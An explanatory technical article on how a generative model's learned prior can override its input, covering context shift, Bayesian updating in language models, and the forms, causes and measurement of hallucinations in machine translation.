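# When a generative model's learned prior overrides its input

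## What it means for a prior to override an input

A conditional generator is a program that produces text, speech or images in response to an input. For example, it might translate a sentence, summarize a report or caption a photograph. Its output depends on both the input and the regularities it learned in training. Usually the two work together. Sometimes the learned regularities determine something that the input should have determined, and the output is fluent and plausible but unfaithful to what the user supplied.

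Shi, Han and colleagues (2023), in *Trusting Your Evidence*, give a compact case. They supplied LLaMA, a language model that Meta released in 2023, with a document listing Argentina's football World Cup wins as 1978, 1986 and 2022, and asked how many World Cups Argentina had won. The model answered "Two". They blame outdated training data in part, which is reasonable, since most writing about Argentina's titles predates the third one. (Three is still the right count. Spain beat Argentina 1–0 in the July 2026 final, as PBS News reported in *PHOTOS* (2026).)

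### The prior and the contextual distribution

A language model generates text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step, the network computes a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. The program then picks the most probable token (greedy decoding) or samples one according to the probabilities, appends it to the text and repeats.

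A network can receive its input in two ways. In an encoder-decoder model, long the standard design for translation, one part of the network processes the source text and another part uses the result to generate the output. A decoder-only model, the design behind most chat systems, continues a single text that contains the document, then the question, then the answer so far. Retrieval-augmented generation adds a search step beforehand, in which the program finds documents relevant to the question and inserts them into the prompt.

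The context, c, is the material that the output should depend on, and x is the query without that material. In the World Cup case, c is the document and x is the question. The **prior**, p(y | x), is the model's distribution over outputs y when the context is withheld. The **contextual distribution**, p(y | c, x), is its distribution when the context is included. *How Persuasive is Your Context?* (Nguyen, Du and colleagues, 2025) uses the same pair under nearly the same names. Both distributions also depend on the tokens already written, so the prior changes as the model writes its answer. Once it has written "Argentina has won two", its next words depend on that "two", whatever the document contains.

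A model's prior includes what researchers call parametric knowledge, the facts that its weights hold after training. It also includes habits of phrasing, the endings of proverbs and a preference for round numbers.

### The context shift

Take two candidate answers, a and b. The log-odds of a over b is the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities, and adding the context changes it by some amount Δ, the **context shift**:

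log [p(a | c, x) / p(b | c, x)] = log [p(a | x) / p(b | x)] + Δ

When each answer is a single token, the log-odds is the difference between the two answers' logits, because softmax divides the exponentials of both by the same total. Δ is then how much the context changes that difference.

An example with invented numbers for the World Cup question shows how this can go wrong. Suppose "two" has probability 0.80 and "three" 0.05 without the document, and 0.50 and 0.40 with it. The log-odds of "three" over "two" rises from −2.77 to −0.22, so Δ is about 2.55. This is a large effect, since the document cuts the odds in favour of "two" from 16:1 to 5:4. But "two" is still more likely, so under greedy decoding the model gives the same answer as it would without the document. If the prior had favoured "two" by only 4:1, the same shift would have put "three" ahead by more than 3:1.

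A model that gives an unfaithful answer may therefore still have used its input. Nguyen and colleagues asked Qwen-2.5 7B, a small open model, 500 questions about official languages, each with a context that contradicted the true answer. In some cases the context made its own answer much more probable, but not the most probable. Such shifts are also why a decoding rule that exaggerates Δ can change LLaMA's answer from "Two" to "Three" without retraining.

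### What Bayes' rule would require

So far the equation is bookkeeping. It holds for any two distributions, since Δ is whatever makes the two sides balance. It acquires content for a coherent reasoner, one whose probabilities obey the rules of probability. For such a reasoner Bayes' rule gives

p(a | c, x) = p(c | a, x) · p(a | x) / p(c | x)

and a matching line for b. Dividing the first by the second cancels p(c | x) and leaves

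Δ = log [p(c | a, x) / p(c | b, x)]

This is the log-likelihood ratio of the context, or how much more probable the document would be if a were true than if b were. It does not depend on the strength of the prior. Suppose that a document listing three winning years is 1,000 times more likely to exist if Argentina has three titles than if it has two. Then Δ should be 6.9, and prior odds of 16 to 1 for "two" should become odds of about 62 to 1 for "three". A shift of 2.55 would be right for a much less reliable source, one that picks the right count out of the two about 93% of the time.

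*Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) applies the same sum of prior odds and evidence to language models, except that the evidence from worked examples in the prompt grows more slowly than the number of examples.

A language model need not be coherent in this sense. It is trained to predict the next token of a text. The probability of an answer given a document comes from one pass through the network, the probability of the document given the answer comes from another pass over differently ordered text, and no part of the training objective ties the two together. More fundamentally, *Are language models rational?* (2024) points out that the probabilities belong to tokens and not to propositions, so it is unclear whether they express degrees of belief at all. "Three", "3" and "Argentina has won" are different continuations that can all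 lead to the same claim.

The measurements mostly support this for models that answer directly. In *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024) tested a consequence of Bayesian updating on data whose order does not matter. If a model generates further observations itself before predicting, its prediction should on average stay the same, because it has learned nothing new. Llama 2, Mistral, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 broke this rule in some settings.

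*Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (Imran, Kendiukhov and colleagues, 2025) provides a more direct test. It plots the observed change in log-odds against the log-likelihood ratio that the same model assigned to the evidence. One example compares Shakespeare with Austen as a favourite author after the words "I prefer reading social observers". A coherent reasoner would produce a line of slope 1. Every model fell short, with slopes of about 0.30 to 0.48 listed for ten models from five families. (In the invented case, a shift of 2.55 where 6.9 was due is a slope of 0.37.) Larger models tended to do better. The result covers only models without instruction tuning, of up to about 15 billion parameters, and Imran and colleagues suspect that the shortfall is related to their evidence phrases being far less probable than the names. Still, shifts that are systematically too small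 would let priors override evidence too often.

Current models follow Bayes' rule more closely when they can reason before answering. In *From Prompts to Posteriors*, Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026) had models classify invented proteins from simulated experiments, with the prior fixed in advance. Models generally violated Bayes' rule when they answered without reasoning. Modern reasoning models computed the correct probabilities exactly where a formula existed and, when they could run code, came close where none did. In *Latent Coherence*, Potash (2026) asked seven frontier models for a probability directly and also for the components needed to compute it. The two results differed on average by 0.08 log-odds for the most coherent model, GPT-6.1 Sol, and by 0.37 for the least coherent, Claude Haiku 5.5. These gaps are modest, since 0.1 log-odds is about 2.5 percentage points near even odds. But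 both studies largely concern probabilities that a model works out and states. A model can do that calculation correctly on request and still write its ordinary answers without any such calculation affecting its token probabilities.

The prior itself is also hard to measure. By the rules of probability, the prior without context, p(y | x), is the average of p(y | c, x) over every context c that might have accompanied the query x, weighted by how likely each context was. Du, Snæbjarnarson and colleagues (2024), in *Context versus Prior Knowledge in Language Models*, use this definition and, because the sum is infinite, estimate it from 600 constructed contexts. *Context-Aware Learning for Neural Machine Translation* (2019) averages over randomly chosen training contexts for the same reason. Most other work runs the model on the query alone. This takes little computation but is only a proxy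 for the average, because the bare query is itself one particular prompt, and possibly an unusual one.

In a toy experiment in *Rationales for Sequential Predictions* (2021), two models learned to name the majority digit in strings of 17 random zeros and ones. They did equally well on full strings. A model should become less sure when it is shown only a few of the digits, but only the model whose training included strings with missing tokens did so.

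Any value of Δ depends on the stand-in used to compute it, and the choice also matters in practice. *Breaking the Likelihood Trap* (2026) compares six substitutes for "no context" and finds that none is best in every case. The bare prompt "Answer:" did better than a lone start-of-text token on school mathematics but markedly worse on Wikipedia text.

### Three situations

The same outward result, an output that follows the prior, can come about in three ways.

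In the first, the context carries little usable evidence. Δ is close to zero for most pairs of candidates, and the prior fills the gap. Liu, Arora and colleagues (2026), in *The Direction of Ignorance*, measured this with the crudest prior there is, the raw frequency of each token in the training text. They split a model's prediction into two factors:

p(token | context) ∝ (token frequency)^λ × (contribution of the context)

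Statisticians call this tempered Bayes. The frequency prior counts in full at λ = 1 and drops out at λ = 0. For prompts that end "we can find the", λ was low after "In the Louvre" and rose as the opening grew vaguer, up to "In this world". Across 200 Wikipedia passages, λ fell as coherent text accumulated. It stayed high when Liu and colleagues shuffled the tokens and jumped back up where they spliced one article onto another, so it tracks the information in the context, not just its length. A coherent reasoner would also fall back on the prior here, so doing so is not a defect in itself, but the output reads just as fluently as output with evidence behind it.

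In the second situation, the context is clear but contradicts a stored fact, which researchers call a knowledge conflict. Examples are the World Cup answer and a chat model that keeps giving a year from its training data although the prompt supplies today's date. Δ is in the right direction but too small to overcome the prior. Du and colleagues illustrate the role of the prior with the sentence "Harry hugged Voldemort", followed by a question about how friendly the two are. The model has learned from many texts that they are enemies, so the sentence should change its answer less than the same sentence about Susie and Alia, for whom it has no such prior. In one model that they examined closely, context did change answers less when the entities were common in the training data. Some of this would occur even in a model that weighed evidence correctly, because a given Δ changes the probability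 less when the prior is already near certainty, so low sensitivity alone does not show that a model weighs evidence badly.

In the third situation, the context resembles something familiar and the model treats it as the familiar thing. Shi and colleagues use a test set called MemoTrap, in which one item asks for a quote that ends in the word "early" and then gives the opening "Better late than". With ordinary decoding, the model wrote "never" instead. This error doesn't involve a conflict over any fact about the world. *Identifying and Mitigating the Influence of the Prior Distribution* (Zhang, Veselovsky and colleagues, 2025) reports a purer example. Llama 3 8B had to decode a word in which each letter had been shifted one place forward in the alphabet. It correctly worked out the letters i, n, f, i, d, e, l one by one, but then gave the decoded word as "infield".

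These situations are not sharply separated. The same model, shown a row of 23 identical letters and asked how many there are, tends to answer with a multiple of ten. If the network cannot count the letters, this is the first situation. If it can, it is outputting a common number instead of a rarer one despite clear evidence. Zhang and colleagues argue that it can count them, because light further training on some numbers restored its accuracy on others.

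### When keeping to the prior is a fault

**Faithfulness** means that the output agrees with the context, whether or not the context is true, while **factuality** means that the output agrees with the world, whatever the context contains. Ji, Lee and colleagues (2022) adopt this division in *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation*, though they note that some researchers treat the source itself as the "fact", which makes the two words mean the same. They also divide unfaithful output into statements that contradict the source and statements that the source neither supports nor contradicts. If an article gives 2019 as the year the first Ebola vaccine was approved, a summary that gives 2021 contradicts it. If the summary adds a remark about Chinese trials of another vaccine, which the article doesn't mention, the remark is neither supported nor contradicted and may even be true.

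LLaMA's "Two" is both unfaithful to its input and wrong, but an answer can also fail in only one of these ways. *Don't Pick a Winner* (Pham Van and Tran, 2026) recounts a case from May 2024 in which a search engine's AI answers advised users to put glue in pizza sauce and to eat a rock a day. Both answers were wrong but faithful to the retrieved pages, a forum joke and a satirical article. A model that had kept to its prior would have been correct but unfaithful to those pages.

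Whether keeping to the prior is a fault therefore depends on the task. Nguyen and colleagues contrast two prompts about Austria. One is an instruction to pretend that the official language is Tagalog, and the only acceptable answer is Tagalog. The other is a statement that, shockingly, a new census has found Tagalog to be the country's most common language, and a good answer is much less obvious. A summary of a news article should stick to the article, while a critique of its objectivity needs outside knowledge. An output counts as prior override only if the context supports something else and the task calls for following the context. The opposite fault is to follow a false context despite having correct knowledge.

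*From Context-Aware to Conflict-Aware* (2026) names the cases a question-answering system meets. In the correction state, the context is right and the model's memory is wrong. In the resistance state, the memory is right and the context is wrong. In the agreement state, the two do not conflict. The agreement state may be the most common outside laboratory tests. Augenstein (2025), in *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge*, reports that conflicts are rare in documents from real searches, and that synthetic test sets exaggerate how often models resist their context.

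When the context and the model conflict, Pham Van and Tran show that choosing which to believe has the same form as the update itself. The log-odds that the context is right and the model wrong equals a prior term plus a term for any evidence that distinguishes the two in the case at hand. The prior term is the log of how often the context is right in such conflicts relative to the model. It depends on where the system is used and can't be determined from any single document. A rule such as "always follow the context" leaves this term out. If a system following that rule scores +1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one, its average score is 2π − 1, where π is the share of contexts that are right. The average is 1 on a curated archive where every document is right, but falls to 0, the score for not answering, when half the documents are wrong.

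## Translations that lose their source: forms and causes

Translation is a good place to study prior override because there is little doubt that the output should follow the source sentence. A translator who believes a sentence is false still has to translate it. The source sentence is the context, and the prior is what the system would write in the target language without a source sentence.

Most of the research on causes dates from about 2018 to 2022 and concerns encoder-decoder networks trained only to translate, usually between two languages. In this literature, a "hallucination" is an output whose content is disconnected from the source, a more serious error than a wrong name or a missing clause.

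### Three forms

Guerreiro, Voita and Martins (2022), in *Looking for a Needle in a Haystack*, trained a German-to-English system on two thirds of a standard corpus and had it translate sentences from the remaining third. Professional translators then labelled 3,415 outputs, most of which automatic filters had marked as suspicious. They found 294 hallucinations in three forms.

- **Oscillatory** hallucinations repeat words or phrases (86 cases). A sentence defining the term aporia became "Aporia is the name of aporia, which is the name of aporia."
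- **Strongly detached** hallucinations are fluent but keep only a fragment of the source (90 cases). A complaint that bus and subway tickets are too expensive, especially in Stockholm, came out as a remark that a hotel "is located in the centre of Stockholm", near the train station.
- **Fully detached** hallucinations keep nothing (118 cases). A sentence inviting guests to go up to their rooms, open the windows and marvel at the view became "The staff were very friendly and helpful."

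Later work has largely kept these categories. *Fact over Fiction* (2026) applies the detached categories to Sinhala, and *HalOmi*, by Dale, Voita and colleagues, annotates hallucinations and omissions in 18 translation directions.

The Stockholm output reads like a line from a booking site, and the training corpus almost certainly contained many such lines. The sentence about opening the windows is also hotel advertising and came from the same corpus. A model trained on hundreds of examples of "The hotel is located in the centre of" will assign that phrase a high probability whenever the source supplies a city and little else that the model can use. The output kept the word "Stockholm" and may have turned the buses into a train station, but the complaint about prices had no visible effect. Even the fully detached example has the right genre, since staff and rooms both belong in hotel text.

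Guerreiro, Voita and Martins found that only 4 of their 44 distinct fully detached outputs were exact copies of training sentences, contrary to an earlier hypothesis that such outputs are copies. The others contained long stretches of text that were frequent in the training data. So the model mostly assembles these sentences from familiar material, as one would expect if it were generating from its prior.

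It can also produce the same sentence again and again. When Vasileva and Sim (2026), in *Fabricator or dynamic translator?*, reused the data, they found "The staff were very friendly and helpful" 104 times, with unrelated sources. They thought that the data looked synthetic. A likelier explanation is that the model had a default sentence, because the sources were real and nobody had altered them. (The filters picked out suspicious outputs, so the count does not indicate how often this happens in ordinary use.)

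### Small changes to the source

Some researchers look for causes by slightly damaging the input. Katherine Lee and colleagues devised a test for this in 2018, and *The Curious Case of Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation* (Raunak, Menezes and Junczys-Dowmunt, 2021) uses a simplified version. It compares texts using BLEU, a score for how many words and short word sequences they share. Researchers first translate a sentence and check that the result somewhat resembles a correct translation. They then insert one common word at the beginning of the source and translate it again. If the new translation shares almost nothing with the old one, it counts as a hallucination under perturbation.

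Lee's group suspected that the decoder, the half of the network that writes the output, was unstable. Their attempts to build a remedy on this idea were inconclusive. Raunak and colleagues proposed instead that the fragile sentences are those that the model has memorised. To measure memorisation, they trained ten models on random subsets of 160,000 German–English sentence pairs from a corpus of talks. The memorisation value of a pair is

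(average score on the pair when training included it) − (average score when training left it out)

A high memorisation value means that the model translates a sentence well only if it has seen that sentence in training. Raunak and colleagues then inserted 30 common words, one at a time, into each of the 100 most memorised sentences and 100 random ones. Fifty-one of the memorised sentences produced at least one hallucination, compared with one of the random sentences.

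The gap is large, but it depends on how one scores the translations, and it shrinks to 8 against 4 under a cruder measure of memorisation that counts only exact matches with the reference. The most memorised pairs are also peculiar texts, such as "gobble, gobble, gobble, gobble" and rules for adding odd and even numbers. Such texts may be fragile for reasons other than memorisation, so the experiment establishes an association but not its cause.

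If memorisation is the cause, this case belongs with the unreadable sources, because the model has learned to link one exact string to one output but little about how the words in the string translate. An extra word breaks the link, so the context shift falls close to zero and the prior determines the output.

This kind of failure is now uncommon in systems with more training data. For *Hallucinations in Large Multilingual Translation Models* (2023), Guerreiro, Alves and colleagues misspelled words, changed capitalization and inserted frequent words in English sentences before translating them into 31 languages. They tested M2M-100, a family of translation models that covers 100 languages, a distilled version of it, and ChatGPT. Every model's average hallucination rate stayed below 0.3%, whether the target language had much training data or little.

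### Bad pairs in the training data

Translation systems learn from sentence pairs that programs collect from the web, and the sentences in some pairs do not match. Raunak and colleagues tested the effect of such noise by adding it deliberately. They trained one model on 160,000 clean pairs and four others on the same pairs plus 21,000 mismatched ones, about 12% of the total. The four models differed only in which side of the mismatched pairs repeated. The table gives their results from German to English on 21 sentences from the corpus that supplied the noise. The last column shows each model's translation of a sentence about an unpleasant situation that "we" want to avoid in future.

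| Bad pairs | Result on the 21 sentences | Example output |
|---|---|---|
| Every source and every target different | 7 hallucinations, none repetitive | "the us, in particular, is not alone." |
| 21 targets, each paired with 1,000 different sources | 9 hallucinations, 8 of them exact copies of a training sentence | "the football player said that he had never experienced a victory like this." |
| 21 sources, each paired with 1,000 different targets | 16 oscillatory outputs | "the us, for example, has been in the past two decades" (and so on) |
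| 21 wrong pairs, each repeated 1,000 times | All 21 wrong translations learned by heart | "that is what she said." |

The model without added noise produced no hallucinations on these sentences. The pattern was similar but weaker from English to German, with 10 oscillatory outputs instead of 16 and only 2 or 3 hallucinations in the first two rows.

The second row is the clearest case of a cause acting through the prior. A model trained on one target sentence paired with a thousand unrelated sources learns that the sentence is likely whatever the source contains, which is correct for that data. None of the 21 test sources were in that model's training data, yet it produced stock sentences for eight of them.

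The third row probably works differently. A source with a thousand different translations provides no information about which words come next, so the model's best prediction is an average over all of them. At each step this average favours common words, which lead back to one another. Here the model has learned from the data that these particular sources are uninformative.

Ordinary quality scores would not have shown any of this. On a separate test set of talks, the clean model scored 33.65 BLEU and the noisy models scored between 33.26 and 34.03.

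Two common ways of making extra training data can multiply the fault. In back-translation, one system translates ordinary text from the target language back into the source language, and another system trains on the resulting pairs. In sequence-level distillation, a small "student" model trains on a larger "teacher" model's translations. Raunak and colleagues estimated the number of faulty pairs automatically by looking for repeated or looping outputs among the 1% of pairs whose meanings match least. The original clean corpus contained 41 suspected cases. A teacher trained without added noise produced 120 when it retranslated that corpus, and a teacher trained on repeated targets produced 688. In back-translations of a million English sentences, the model trained on repeated targets produced 7,280 suspected cases, and the one trained on repeated sources produced only 3. The estimate misses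 many looping outputs, so the 3 is probably too low. They did not train students on this data.

There is some evidence that web noise has the same effect at full scale. Guerreiro, Alves and colleagues found toxic language in more than one in eight of the hallucinations that M2M-100 and its distilled version, SMaLL100, produced in Tamil. The same toxic sentences appeared for many different sources and from models of different sizes. When they searched the web data behind the training set, they found reference translations that matched them exactly. SMaLL100 also reproduced some of M2M-100's toxic outputs word for word.

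### How one wrong word leads to the next

Another proposed cause is exposure bias, a mismatch between how a translation model is trained and how it is used. During training, the model predicts each word of a correct translation given the correct words before it. In use, it has to continue from its own words, which may be wrong. Training includes no beginnings that contradict the source, so it doesn't teach the model to give them less weight.

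Wang and Sennrich (2020), in *On Exposure Bias, Hallucination and Domain Shift in Neural Machine Translation*, tested this with a German-to-English system they trained only on medical text. Hallucinations made up 1–2% of its translations on medical sentences, but 33–35% on legal, technical and Koranic text and film subtitles. For example, a Koranic instruction not to listen to those who deny the truth became "Do not drive or use machines."

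The translation begins reasonably with "Do not", since the German contains "nicht". But in medical leaflets "Do not" has a few very common continuations. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the prior after these two words favours "drive" over "listen" by 500 to 1, and that the German verb provides a context shift of 4 towards "listen", which multiplies its odds by about 55. "Drive" is still favoured by about 9 to 1. At the start of a sentence the prior is usually much flatter. If it had favoured the wrong word by only 5 to 1, the same shift would have put the right word ahead by about 11 to 1.

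Once the model has wrongly written "drive", it is very unlikely to return to the meaning of the source. No fluent English sentence that begins "Do not drive" translates the line, so the source no longer makes any particular next word more likely. But after "drive", the leaflets make each remaining word of the stock phrase "or use machines" highly probable.

Wang and Sennrich measured this effect by having the model assign probabilities to correct translations of the unfamiliar text and to random medical sentences of the same length. The model gave the correct translations clearly higher probability only for the first few words. After that, it gave the words of both about the same probability, so a hallucination is hardly penalized beyond its opening words.

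This also explains why considering more candidates can make translations worse. Beam search keeps several partial translations at each step, then chooses the one with the highest total probability, which is the product of its word probabilities. Suppose the first word of a faithful translation has probability 0.4 and the next five have 0.5 each, while the first word of a stock phrase has probability 0.1 and the next five have 0.8 each. The total is about 0.013 for the faithful translation and 0.033 for the stock phrase. Greedy decoding takes the faithful first word and never finds the stock phrase, while a wide beam finds the stock phrase and chooses it. In Wang and Sennrich's two baseline systems, hallucinations on unfamiliar text rose from 27–28% with a single candidate to 37–39% with a beam of 50.

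To test whether exposure bias is really to blame, they continued training with an objective that avoids it. In minimum risk training, the model generates several complete translations ỹ of a source c, and training lowers their expected error against the correct translation y:

risk = Σ p(ỹ | c, x) · error(ỹ, y)

The model thus learns from sentences it began itself, including bad ones. Hallucinations fell from 35% to 29% in one baseline and from 33% to 26% in the other. The Koranic line became "Do not apply to dleugner", which is poor English but at least keeps most of the German word for a denier, "Ableugner".

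On this evidence, exposure bias is a real but probably minor cause. About four fifths of the hallucinations remained after minimum risk training, whereas moving from medical to unfamiliar text had raised the rate at least sixteenfold. Minimum risk training may also help for reasons unrelated to exposure bias. *Analyzing the Source and Target Contributions to Predictions in Neural Machine Translation* (2020) examines the supposed over-reliance on earlier words more directly. The idea still influences practice. In *Multi-Hypothesis Distillation of Multilingual Neural Translation Models for Low-Resource Languages*, Galiano-Jiménez, Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues (2025) train small models on several translations of each sentence, partly to expose them to a wider range of beginnings.

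### Could the model read the source?

Exposure bias and repeated targets strengthen the prior. Unfamiliar text weakens the source's influence, because the model cannot extract much information from it. Yan, Meng and Zhou (2022), in *Probing Causes of Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translations*, tested for this weakness in an English–German translation network trained mostly on news and similar text. They froze the network and trained a simple classifier to predict the translated words from each layer's internal values. On a test set of talks, the classifier predicted 39.0% of words correctly from the embeddings, the vectors that represent individual source tokens before further processing, but only 28.6% on the subset of sentences where the network hallucinated. The gap remained in later encoder layers.

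Much of the trouble was therefore present before the network combined the words into a sentence. However, Yan and colleagues' criterion for a hallucination was crude. It counted any translation that shared almost no words with the reference, which must include some free but accurate translations.

Guerreiro, Alves and colleagues tested three sizes of the multilingual model M2M-100 on Wikipedia sentences translated to or from English. For languages with little training data, average hallucination rates were 11% to 15% across the three sizes, but the medians were only 1% to 3%, so a few languages accounted for most of the hallucinations. The largest model produced none for languages with plenty of data. Detached outputs were more common in languages with little data, while oscillation made up most of the few hallucinations in other languages. Unlike in Wang and Sennrich's experiment, medical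 text did not consistently increase hallucinations, probably because the 7.5 billion training pairs from the web already covered most subjects.

Hallucination in the scarce languages depends on the model as well as on a weak source. The distilled model SMaLL100 hallucinated in only 2.4% of translations for these languages. It has a decoder of 3 layers instead of 12, and its training gave every language pair equal weight. Guerreiro, Alves and colleagues suggest that the small decoder has to rely more on the source. If so, weakening the decoder, which holds most of the prior, reduces hallucination without making the source easier to read. This remains a hypothesis because SMaLL100 differs from its teacher in several ways.

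German and English have abundant data, so the model can usually read the source well. Guerreiro, Voita and Martins took 200 suspicious translations, generated ten alternatives for each by randomly switching off parts of the network, and used an automatic quality score to choose the best. The share of correct translations rose from 33% to 85%, and hallucinations fell to a third of their original number. A model that produces a correct translation on another attempt must have had the necessary information the first time. In those cases the error arose during generation, and the prior, including the influence of the words already generated, is a better explanation than a failure to read the source. Fully detached outputs were the hardest to repair, which fits their closer connection to repeated training text.

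### Large language models fail in other ways

These experiments largely no longer apply to current systems for the major languages. General language models now do much of the translating. Their context has two parts, the source text and the instruction to translate it, and the output can become detached from either. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025) build a test around this distinction in *Challenging Multilingual LLMs*. According to Slator's *Alibaba Flags Hallucination Risks in Multilingual AI Translation*, they define instruction detachment as translating into the wrong language or not at all, and source detachment as adding or omitting content.

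Guerreiro, Alves and colleagues had already found in March 2023 that ChatGPT failed differently from older translation models. When they gave it damaged source text, its failures were often translations into the wrong language, extra text after the translation, or refusals to translate. In one case it replied that an English sentence could not be translated into Vietnamese because the sentence was in English. ChatGPT never got stuck repeating characters, as the older models often did, and most of its failures disappeared when the researchers sampled again.

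A chat model has learned many ways to respond to a text besides translating it, whereas a model trained only to translate has no other task to switch to. In *Finding the Translation Switch*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) looked for the internal signal that selects translation in Gemma 2 2B, a small model from Google. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks a model's internal values into thousands of "features", few of which are active at once. Of the 1,004 features that were active in most translation prompts, 45 pushed the model's internal state in nearly the same direction.

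Switching off such features in one late layer raised the hallucination rate in English-to-Chinese translation by 48 percentage points. Doubling the strength of a single feature lowered the rate from 19.2% to 10.4%. The same feature, which Wu and colleagues had identified using only Chinese translations, also reduced the rate from 30.8% to 17.9% for Japanese, from 29.5% to 16.4% for Russian and from 42.5% to 29.5% for Arabic.

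These baseline rates are much higher than those of the older systems, but they measure something broader. A language model judged the outputs and counted any unfaithful one, including empty replies, wrong languages and refusals. The stronger feature also made the model more likely to open with a label such as "Translation:". That seems to be how the feature works, since a model that has written "Translation:" is very likely to translate next. The same dependence on earlier words produced "Do not drive or use machines", but here it improved the output.

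Fine-tuning supports the view that the small model hallucinated mainly because it had not learned the task well. After training on 20,000 randomly chosen sentence pairs, its hallucination rate for Chinese fell from 19.2% to 3.6%. The rate fell to 0.9% when Wu and colleagues instead chose good translations that activated the features least. Training on 20,000 pairs is unlikely to have taught the model to read English.

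Vasileva and Sim, who work at the machine translation provider Language Weaver, describe the failures that remain in commercial use. They sort extra material in translations by how much of the output it takes up, from most to least. The first group includes refusals to translate swearing, threats or copyrighted text, and replies that discuss the source instead of translating it. Next are translations with an added preamble such as "Translation into Italian:", the kind of phrase that the feature in Gemma encourages. The last group is translations with one or two extra words that fit so well that a reader would not suspect them.

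Those small additions are the closest modern equivalent of the Stockholm hotel. An English sentence mentioned "its nuclear and ballistic missile program" without naming a country, and the Dutch translation named North Korea. A balcony's sea view became "breathtaking" in Italian, and a large screen became "large and bright". The rest of each sentence was accurate, so the model was clearly using the source. It added what usually accompanies such words in its training text.

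The same tendency to add information can also improve a translation. Vasileva and Sim also found "NSW" expanded to "New South Wales", and "Al's was around the corner" translated with the Italian for "Al's shop". Human translators make such additions deliberately to help readers who lack the background. Whether an addition is a fault depends on whether the source supports it. The context supports "shop" by implication, and may even support "North Korea" if an earlier sentence named the country. An automatic check for unmatched words could not distinguish supported additions from unsupported ones. On 197 Italian translations, it flagged 17 of the 22 that contained additions, but also 59 that did not, mostly because of loose wording or errors in matching the words.

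### Languages with little training text

Machine translation is still least reliable for low-resource languages. *Is Machine Translation Ready for the Next Crisis or Pandemic?* (Bansal, Lewis and colleagues, 2026) tested commercial systems on sentences about COVID-19 in 36 languages, most recently in May and June 2026. All the systems did well in widely used languages. In low-resource languages, the language models, which included GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and Claude Haiku 4.5, generally did worse than dedicated translation services, though GPT-5.4 was the best system for translating into Burmese and Kinyarwanda.

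Some of the models' failures were in following the instruction. When asked for Kurmanji Kurdish, GPT-5.4 and Gemini wrote everything in Sorani, another variety of Kurdish. Other failures were tied to the source or target language, with Dinka, Kanuri and Nigerian Fulfulde causing problems throughout. Some systems scored below 5 BLEU when translating from English into certain low-resource languages, including Dinka, and a translation that scores under 10 is almost useless. Bansal and colleagues treat such scores from language models as a sign of hallucination. However, BLEU measures overlap with a reference translation, so these scores cannot be compared with the 11% to 15% hallucination rate for M2M-100.

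Scores were generally much higher for translation into English than out of it, especially for the scarce languages. Bansal and colleagues attributed this to the vast amount of English in the training data. Guerreiro, Alves and colleagues had similarly found that M2M-100 hallucinated more often when translating out of English than into it.

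## Measuring the influence of the source and detecting its loss

If a model translates a German complaint about ticket prices as a sentence about a hotel, only a user who reads German can notice the error, and even that user cannot tell how much the source contributed to the output. Researchers have tried to measure that contribution inside the network, both to test explanations such as exposure bias and to warn users when there is no correct translation to compare against.

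### Dividing a prediction between source and prefix

A translation model chooses each word using the source tokens and the target prefix, the words it has already written. In *Analyzing the Source and Target Contributions to Predictions in Neural Machine Translation*, Voita, Sennrich and Titov measure the relative contribution of each to a prediction by adapting layer-wise relevance propagation, a method first developed for image models.

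The method starts from the logit of the most probable next token, treats it as one unit of "relevance" and traces it backwards through the network. Each neuron passes its relevance to the neurons that feed into it. In a simple layer, neuron i contributes z_ij to neuron j, which is the activation of i times the weight of the connection. If j has relevance R_j, then, leaving aside a constant term, i receives

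R(i ← j) = R_j · z⁺_ij / Σ_k z⁺_kj

where z⁺ equals z when z is positive and 0 otherwise. If three inputs contribute 3, 1 and −2, the first receives three quarters of the relevance, the second a quarter and the third nothing. The fractions add up to one, so the total relevance is the same in every layer. The softmax inside attention and the normalisation steps do not have this simple form, and Voita and colleagues approximate them with linear functions first.

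In an encoder-decoder model, some relevance passes from each decoder layer to the encoder and ends up on the source tokens. The rest ends up on the prefix. At every step t, therefore,

R_t(source) + R_t(prefix) = 1

The first word has no prefix, so its source share is 1.

A source share divides up the logit of one token in a single run, whereas the context shift Δ compares two candidates with and without the context. A source token can have a large share even in a wrong prediction. The formula for the share also ignores evidence against a word. Voita and colleagues tried counting positive and negative contributions equally but rejected the resulting patterns after looking at them, so the choice of formula rests partly on visual judgement.

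They applied the method to English-to-French models and averaged over 1,000 sentence pairs of equal length. The source share fell as the model generated more of the translation, with a large drop at the end-of-sentence token. This decline is not a fault in itself, because late in a sentence the model has fewer decisions to make about content and grammar restricts its choices more.

The prefix experiments are more directly relevant to hallucination. When Voita and colleagues gave a model the beginning of an unrelated French sentence, the source share dropped sharply at every position, even if the false beginning was only one token long. The model that had written "Do not drive" and continued with "or use machines" was in this situation. Models that learned from their own attempts through minimum risk training kept the highest source share. Replacing 10% of the target words with random ones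 during training also raised the share, while doing the same to source words lowered it. A model therefore relies less on whichever input its training made unreliable. These results show more directly the over-reliance on the prefix that Wang and Sennrich had inferred from hallucination rates.

In a comparison of models trained on 1 million to 30 million sentence pairs, more training data raised the source share and concentrated it on fewer source tokens. So extra data does not simply strengthen the prior at the expense of the source. During training, the source share first fell, then rose, then fell slightly, with most of the change in the first stage. Plausibly, a model learns common target-language phrases before it learns which source words they translate.

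### Is a low source share a sign of hallucination?

In *Towards Opening the Black Box of Neural Machine Translation*, Ferrando, Gállego and colleagues (2022) offer ALTI+, a measure that takes less computation. The output of an attention block is a sum of vectors, one for each input token, and ALTI+ treats a token's contribution as larger the closer its vector is to that sum. If two tokens supply the vectors (3, 0) and (1, 0), the sum is (4, 0), and the vectors are at distances 1 and 3 from it. Subtracting each distance from the length of the sum gives 3 and 1, or shares of 75% and 25%. ALTI+ then combines these shares across layers by multiplying them along every path from input to output. It stops before the final softmax, so its shares describe the network's internal state and not the support for any particular word.

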